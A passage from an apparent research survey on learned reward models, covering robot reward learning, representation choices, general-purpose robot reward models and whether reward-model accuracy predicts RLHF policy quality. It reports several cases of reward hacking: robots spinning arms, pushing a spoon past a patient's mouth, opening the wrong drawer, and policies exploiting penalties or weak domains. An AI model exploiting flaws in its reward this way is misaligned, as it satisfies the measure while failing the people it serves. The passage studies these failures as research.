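| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the problem was the rewards rather than the reinforcement learning.

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward network learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. This fits the training data, but it rewards the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth until it is behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with success, and the policy learned to spin the robot's arm very fast.

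Changing the inputs helped more than adding labels. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. In the scratching task, more data and larger networks were not enough. Performance improved drastically after adding an input for whether the robot had just scratched the target, even though the existing inputs already contained enough information to work this out. These results suggest that better features help, although people supplied the features here.

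Tien and colleagues also used EPIC to compare reward models trained on noisy and noise-free preferences. Those trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward on states from the training data, but further from it on states that the policies reached during reinforcement learning. A penalty for leaving the training distribution made the policies worse, because they exploited the penalty too.

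### Learning features before the reward

Some earlier methods learn features first, so that less has to be learned from preference labels. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. The method trains a network to represent each game state as 64 numbers, using a preference loss and self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. Using both worked better than using either alone.

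*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) freezes a pretrained network and fits a linear reward on top. The embeddings of a demonstration's states add up to one vector Φ, so its total reward is w·Φ, and trying new weights w takes very little computation. The method draws many sets of weights that fit the preferences, which gives a range of plausible rewards. It beat T-REX, which fits a single reward, on three of five games.

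In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people which two of three trajectories were most similar. They used the answers to train a representation that places similar behaviours close together, then reused it to learn different people's rewards on different tasks. The representation is meant to capture what people notice, so that learning each new reward takes few preference labels.

*VIP* (2022) produces rewards without human judgements. It pretrains an image representation on videos of people, using an objective related to contrastive learning over time, and bases the reward on the distance between the current image and a goal image in that representation. VIP outperformed earlier pretrained visual representations in a wide range of robot-learning tests and let real robots learn from a handful of trajectories. However, the reward may fall when a robot has to make a detour, such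 as pulling back to get a better grip, because it moves away from the goal image.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a person's intent from preferred and non-preferred behaviour. It then matches each new state to a training state that is equivalent given that intent. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, it beat methods that match states by appearance or general meaning.

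### Well-tuned baselines

Gains from representation learning can disappear when the baseline is well tuned. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) tested five methods on ten tasks in which agents learn by copying demonstrations. The methods beat plain imitation on average, but so did image augmentation, which trains the agent on randomly altered copies of its images. None of the five consistently improved on augmentation, although all five helped on one group of tasks when trained alongside the policy.

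On one task, the apparent benefit of pretraining depends on the baseline. Pretraining with each of the five methods scored 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.74 for augmentation alone. But plain imitation without augmentation also scored 0.81, so the 0.74 baseline was weak because augmentation hurt performance on this task.

Learned representations may help more with predicting rewards than with copying actions. An agent's next action can depend on a few degrees of rotation, while reward often depends on something easy to see, such as whether the agent is in a coloured region. In one game, the learned embeddings grouped states by expected reward but not by the expert's action. However, pretraining did little for a second imitation method, whose discriminator resembles a reward model. Chen, Toyer and colleagues do not count this as a direct test, because such a discriminator generally doesn't converge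 to a valid reward.

### Dividing a state into objects and attributes

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that representation matters. Its method, StateFactory, works in text environments. At each step, a language model turns the observation and the goal into lists of objects with attributes. An embedding model then measures how well the two lists match.

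Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, and the mug is hot but still on the table. If the similarity is 1.0 for temperature and 0.4 for location, the mug scores 0.7. The reward is the average score over all objects in the goal.

The evaluation of StateFactory used 2,454 trajectories from five environments, covering household chores, science experiments, text games, online shopping and block stacking. StateFactory's average EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best representation-free baseline, in which the same language model scored progress directly. These distances correspond to correlations of about 0.82 and 0.79, a small difference. The baseline did better on text games and block stacking.

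The ablation gives clearer support. The distance fell from 0.57 with raw observations to 0.43 with a text summary of the state, 0.35 with a list of objects and 0.30 with separate attributes. When an agent used StateFactory's scores to choose between actions, its success rate on household tasks rose from 34% to 56%.

Reward models trained on a single environment generalised badly. Shen, Chen and colleagues report that error rose by an average of 138% outside the training domain. In 16 of the 20 transfers between environments, the trained model did worse than a baseline whose score rises with time. The model trained on shopping had a distance of 0.707 from the true reward on both household tasks and text games, which means its scores were uncorrelated with the true reward.

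Training on broader data solved much of this problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all five environments averaged 0.282, slightly better than StateFactory, whose language model had 20 billion parameters. Structured states are therefore most useful when there are no labels from the new domain.

### General-purpose robot reward models

The leading robot reward models start from vision-language models, which are pretrained on images and text. RoboReward and Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) both use Qwen3-VL. Each takes a video and an instruction, so one reward model can serve many tasks.

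RoboReward rates a whole episode from 1 to 5. Most public robot data show successful attempts, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with different instructions or cutting them short. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained without these examples, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Its error on natural successes and failures from one robot platform barely changed, so the added failures mainly helped with the other robots and scenes.

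Robometer was trained on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. It uses a hidden state after each video frame to predict progress, and another hidden state to predict which of two videos shows the better attempt. The progress target for a successful demonstration is the fraction of the video that has elapsed.

The table shows how parts of this design affected results on unfamiliar data. Ranking is Kendall's τ between the final scores and the quality of the attempts, and the last column gives the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos.

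| Version | Ranking | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons added | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| With failed attempts also added | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Without the vision-language backbone | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Adding comparisons greatly improved ranking, even without failed attempts. The final scores come from the progress output, so the comparison task probably helped by improving the shared hidden states. The pretrained backbone appears essential, but its replacement also had a different design and only 500 million parameters, so the lack of pretraining may not explain the whole drop in performance.

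### Tests on new tasks, scenes and robots

RoboReward's own benchmark tests new tasks, using 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. None of the task descriptions appear in the training data, but the episodes come from the same source datasets. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.89 for the Qwen model it was built from and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini. RoboReward's accuracy was uneven, with an error of 1.39 points on one two-armed robot.

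A harder test of Robometer used 976 trajectories from three institutions, with varied camera angles. Three of the six embodiments, which included human hands, were absent from its training data. Robometer scored 0.64 on ranking, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model. It scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so some of its lead comes from having more data.

Unlike those two tests, *RoboValue* (2026) isolates the effect of changing the robot by keeping the task goals the same. Across 14 tasks on the new robot, Robometer scored between 55 and 100, while LIV, an earlier model that compares images with language, scored between 6 and 95.

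General-purpose models have become strong competitors to specialised robot reward models. *D&A* (2026) tested reward models on 54 new trajectories. A general model scored 0.67 when it described each video before assessing it, but about 0.44 when simply prompted. Robometer scored 0.56 and RoboReward 0.43.

The largest independent comparison is *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. The best evaluators' final scores were good enough to choose between completed attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, had a ranking score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Robometer and 0.31 for the smaller RoboReward model.

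Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. When the state of the task got worse, for example because the robot dropped an object, Robometer's score fell in 26% of cases and RoboReward's in 4%. In successful videos, both models' scores had correlations above 0.8 with elapsed time. This is a common measure of quality, but a model that output only the elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Larger backbones did little to help. RynnValue, another robot reward model, scored almost the same at detecting rises and falls with 4 billion parameters (0.509) as with 8 billion (0.511).

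### Training robots with these scores

Robot reward models can still be useful for training. On two tasks absent from its training data, RoboReward raised a real robot arm's success rates from 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80%. Human rewards raised those rates to 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

A robot's success rate can rise even as it makes a particular mistake more often, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained its policy with Robometer's scores. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

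Robometer had separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850 beforehand, but most of those failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.539.

As with language models, the best policy under a KL penalty reweights each outcome by e^(score / penalty weight). Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures each make up 20% of attempts and score 0.8, while the other 60% are ordinary failures that score 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, successes and wrong-drawer failures each grow to about 37% of attempts. Wrong-drawer failures become more common because they score higher than ordinary failures, even though they only tie with successes.

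The problem carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer. Luo and colleagues largely prevented it by redrawing the simulated images so that every object not named in the instruction appeared in its original position. Robometer then gave no credit for opening the wrong drawer. Training on the resulting scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, but this method requires a simulator that can redraw the scene.

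## Do better reward-model representations lead to better trained policies?

The robot that opened the wrong drawer had learned from a reward model that separated successes from failures fairly well. Language-model experiments show similar gaps between a reward model's test results and the quality of the policy trained with it. In the CausalRM comparison, for example, reward models with nearly the same accuracy on unfamiliar maths produced policies of very different quality, so pairwise accuracy evidently misses something that matters in training.

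### Accuracy predicts best-of-n well

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, all written by an open model called Tülu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven benchmarks of maths, programming, knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

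Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how people rate a policy trained with it. Each of nine reward models scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on the resulting pairs. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. Accuracy on PPE's human preference data was the best predictor of the policies' ratings, with an overall correlation of 0.77.

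With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the best result among many combinations of metric and domain, so it is somewhat optimistic. The policies' ratings were also close together. The best policy was rated 38 points above the starting model, equivalent to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

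A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the policy's rating better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, which would make a high average a poor safeguard.

### Accuracy predicts reinforcement learning poorly

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The table shows four of the reward models, all trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

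| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The Llama-based reward model was the best of the 17 on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. PPO with the Tülu-based model in the first row, which was trained on the same data, raised the policy's average by 6.3 points. Two other Llama-based reward models also did poorly under PPO, and changing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

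Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Sharing pretrained weights is apparently not enough, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses written by their own base model, though they do not show that this causes the PPO result. Because the experiment used only one starting policy, it can't rule out that these Llama-based reward models would have given poor results with any policy.

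Policies also scored lower, though by less, when the PPO prompts were absent from the reward model's training data. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies scoring 57.0 and 58.5, while two trained on Tülu data produced policies scoring 59.5 and 60.3. Those two Tülu reward models were trained with identical settings, yet their policies differed by 0.8 points, so part of the difference between the Skywork and Tülu results may be chance.

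Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO scores is about 0.72. That figure depends on three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately made inaccurate by training them on flipped labels. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.72, mainly because the Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the lowest PPO scores. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy in both lineage and prompts, RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the resulting policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. In these experiments, very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies, but above a moderate level of accuracy, further improvement made no visible difference.

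These PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any decline later in training, when a more robust reward model should help most.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also reports only a weak relationship between accuracy on RewardBench and policy regret, the quality a policy loses by learning from an imperfect reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B more often gave a bad reason for a correct verdict, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. This happened in 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

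Lai and colleagues report correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between reward-model accuracy and policy quality. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The low figures are largely due to the one collapsed policy. Across the six other reward models whose results they list, plain accuracy correlates with policy quality at 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark.

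### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Best-of-n and the DPO procedure that Frick and colleagues used depend only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why those gaps matter.

They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the responses a policy is likely to write to a prompt. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, and two reward models score them:

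| Response | True quality | Careful model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |

The careful model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the rough one reverses B and C. A basic policy-gradient step changes each response's logit by the product of the step size, the response's probability, and its score minus the average score. With a step size of 1, A's logit rises by 0.167 under the rough model and by 0.003 under the careful one. The policy's average true quality rises from 0.5 to 0.541 with the rough model, but only to 0.501 with the careful one.

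Accuracy still matters because it affects what the policy learns. If the rough model had given its highest score to C, the policy would have got worse just as quickly.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result covers any reward, including the true one, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that the best reward model can differ between policies, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical responses well but barely separate another's. The results on perfectly accurate reward models and on differences between policies assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable logit for every possible response.

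With a linear reward head, the variance of the rewards equals uᵀΣu, where u is the head's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states of the policy's responses. A representation is therefore useful for training only if it separates this particular policy's responses along u. A method that makes scores more uniform, such as the penalty on differences between paraphrases, could slow learning if most of a policy's responses to a prompt are near-paraphrases of each other.

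In the example, multiplying the careful model's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, has a similar effect because it divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. But rescaling real scores also magnifies any random error they contain. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and say that the implications of their theory extend to GRPO.

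### The experiment on reward variance

Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Five of their reward models differed only in how many training prompts were paired with the policy's own responses instead of responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth was the true reward with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

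| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the uncompressed true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

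After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations were calculated from six reward models, and the negative one comes partly from including a perfectly accurate model that was built to fail. The researchers note that its sign can change if different models are selected.

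In a second experiment, they trained several policies with four published reward models, including two of Yang and colleagues' GRMs. The best reward model varied from policy to policy, and it was not always the most accurate one. A 2-billion-parameter model was the least accurate on RewardBench and had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

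### Why a fixed reward model gets worse as the policy improves

A reward model's weights usually stay fixed during reinforcement learning, while the policy's responses change. Some responses move into regions of the representation that the preference pairs never covered, where training has not tested the direction of u.

Accuracy can also fall without any new kind of error. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and both follow bell curves. At the start of training, the standard deviation is 1 for the quality of the policy's responses and 0.3 for the errors, so the reward model ranks about 91% of pairs correctly. Later, the policy has stopped writing its worst responses, and the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.2. With errors of the same size, accuracy drops to about 69%, because the reward model has to make finer distinctions and error accounts for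 more of the difference between scores.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses would help with both problems, but collecting new labels and updating a large backbone at every step takes a lot of money and compute.

### R2M: giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a way to update the reward model during training without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward head information from the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy does.

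The policy computes a hidden state for every token as it writes a response. The reward model reads the same response and produces its usual final hidden state, H. A small attention module then uses H to decide which of the policy's hidden states are relevant, and combines them into a second vector, Ĥ. The reward head scores a mixture of the two:

mixed state = ω · H + (1 − ω) · Ĥ

The weight ω starts at 1, so at first the reward model works as usual. The weight then falls along a cosine curve, reaching its minimum of 0.6 or 0.7 before the halfway point of training.

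After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the reward head, leaving the backbone frozen. It uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in each group as the chosen and rejected ones, so the labels come from the reward model's own scores. The loss gives 70% of the weight to Bradley–Terry loss and 30% to a term meant to prevent nearly equal scores within a group. That term standardises the group's scores, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and penalises high entropy.

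Standardising the scores partly defeats this purpose. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 have the same standardised values as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the term doesn't distinguish narrow gaps from wide ones. It does favour groups in which one response stands out.

The table compares R2M with three alternatives under RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The first two columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last gives the share of Reddit summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary.

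| Reward model | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Llama 3 8B policy | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained on more preference pairs beforehand | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the head updated during training | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M did best in every column, and the results under GRPO were similar. For the Llama policy, updating the head alone gave 2.6 points of the 6.1-point gain. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, below that of the fixed reward model, so the content of those states matters. But Huang and colleagues did not feed the reward model's own token-by-token hidden states through the same attention module, so the benefit might come from reading more than the last token, regardless of which model supplies the hidden states.

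The updated reward models' accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The gain is surprising because the models learned from their own labels. One possible reason is that the best and worst of eight responses are easier to tell apart than an average pair, so these labels may be more reliable than the reward model's accuracy suggests.

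### What the R2M bound assumes

Huang and colleagues support R2M with limits on the average error of its scores:

error of R2M ≤ √(1 − γ) · C + L · D

error of an ordinary reward model ≤ C + L · D

D measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from the starting distribution, and C and L are constants. γ is the cosine similarity between the combined hidden state and an ideal one that reflects true human preference. If γ is 0.75, the first term is half as large for R2M.

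The argument assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the attention module has learned something useful, but nobody can measure γ directly because the ideal hidden state is unknown. The argument also assumes that a reward model given the ideal hidden state would have an error of at most L · D, and so would have no error before the policy drifts. Finally, both formulas are upper bounds, so a smaller upper bound for R2M does not prove that its actual error is smaller.

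The paper's formula implies that the relative benefit shrinks as drift increases, although the paper claims the opposite. With C = 1 and γ = 0.75, the limit falls by 50% when there is no drift (from 1 to 0.5), but by only 10% when L · D is 4 (from 5 to 4.5). The case for R2M therefore depends on the experiments.

### Larger reward models in Nemotron-Cascade

A larger backbone is a simpler way to get more reliable scores. Wang and colleagues, who saw training become unstable or collapse on prompts unfamiliar to the reward model, also compared reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters while developing Nemotron-Cascade. They trained all four on the same preference data and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

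The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, after adjustment for style. With the smallest reward model, scores rose mainly because responses got longer, and much of the improvement disappeared after the style adjustment. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter model also scored about 3 points higher on the AIME25 maths problems than the one trained with the smallest. On RewardBench, the smallest and largest reward models were only 3.2 points apart, at 92.0% and 95.2%.

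Training with the smallest reward model also collapsed early unless the researchers changed the algorithm. The table shows how long training ran before the best checkpoint. All three versions include a KL penalty.

| Setup with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Steps | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally in the loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
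| Every response counts equally in the loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with scores squeezed between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures, and adding them made little difference or did slight harm.

RLHF with even the largest reward model improved only part of what users want. An 8-billion-parameter policy gained 18 points on Arena-Hard, but its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey exact instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. Wang and colleagues think the qualities people prefer can conflict with such constraints. Later training, which included a stage with automatic checkers for these constraints, raised the IFEval score to 83.7.

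### Scale and data compared with special objectives

More and better data can improve a reward model more than most special objectives do. Skywork's first-generation reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1 on RewardBench 2, and its second-generation model with the same base scored 84.1. A second-generation model with only 3 billion parameters scored 74.7. The first generation drew on about 80,000 preference pairs, and the second on up to 40 million. TCRM, which trains scores at earlier tokens, changed the stronger reward models' scores on this benchmark by only about a point.

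The Skywork developers changed how they selected and labelled the data as well as how much they used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. It also doesn't include a trained policy. Given the PPO results above, an 11-point gain on RewardBench 2 is good evidence of better best-of-n selection but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning would produce a better policy.

The reward variance experiment is more informative about fresh data, since its five learned reward models had the same backbone and loss. Training on the policy's own responses instead of UltraFeedback responses raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. Using the policy's responses for 75% of the prompts gave nearly the same benefit and kept much more of the accuracy on other text. In a different setup, the BSR penalty gained only about 1 point on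 responses from new language models. Fresh labels were free in the simulation because ArmoRM supplied them, but a developer would have to pay people or trust an AI judge.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether preference pretraining still helps once a developer has a good labelled dataset. They trained one reward model from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model, which had already learned from about 15 million forum comparisons, and another from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The WorldPM version led early on, but the ordinary one overtook it and finished with 95.2% on RewardBench, compared with 94.1% for the WorldPM version. This fits the WorldPM paper's finding that the benefit shrinks as the amount of labelled data grows, although RewardBench scores are too close to the maximum to reveal small advantages.

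Special objectives can still be useful. R2M improved policies in its chat experiments even though the reward model there, Skywork's second-generation Llama 3.1 8B, led RewardBench 2 in 2025. An objective that adds a few points may also be worthwhile for a developer who can't afford a larger backbone or new labels. To show when it is the better choice, researchers would need to test an objective at several scales and compare it with spending the same budget on fresh labels.

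### Weaknesses the experiments share

Many of the policy results depend on another model's judgement of the outputs. The experiments on GRM, BSR and reward variance treat the scores of a second, "gold" reward model as the truth, including its errors, and those on BSR and reward variance both use ArmoRM. Most studies without a gold model use an AI judge, such as GPT-4 for InfoRM and Gemini 3 Pro for TCRM. These judges are themselves biased by length and style, and several of the methods are meant to remove those same biases. Maths answers can be checked by a program instead, but maths results provide little evidence about helpfulness or tone.

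The evidence is also limited because much of it comes from reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and gains often shrink as models and datasets grow. Adding intra-trajectory consistency to GRM, for example, helped much less with a larger backbone and more data. The Nemotron-Cascade results show the same pattern for measures that stabilise training.

Few papers repeat their reinforcement learning runs often enough to measure chance variation. Razin and colleagues ran each configuration three times, while Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for R2M. On a benchmark of about 800 prompts, a win rate near 30% has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points, before counting variation between training runs. R2M's gain of 6.1 points for the Llama policy is probably real, but its gain of 2.9 points for the Qwen policy is less certain.

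Poorly tuned baselines may also account for some gains. In Nemotron-Cascade, changes to the training algorithm alone added about 4 points on Arena-Hard with the same reward model, as much as many papers claim for a new method. Backbone choices can matter even more. A reward model built on Qwen3-14B scored 46.4% on RewardBench in "thinking" mode and 91.7% with that mode off. In the R2M experiments, two of the alternatives made summaries about 8 points worse than a fixed reward model did, which suggests they were not well tuned for that task.

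These methods have often done worse when other groups tested them. GRM improved one backbone and harmed another in the GRAM experiments, InfoRM ruined a maths policy in the CausalRM comparison, and BSR made no difference to the average RewardBench score of a 2-billion-parameter model. All three tests were run by researchers promoting a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own. The WorldPM test is more neutral because Wang and colleagues had no competing method and were choosing a reward model for their own use.
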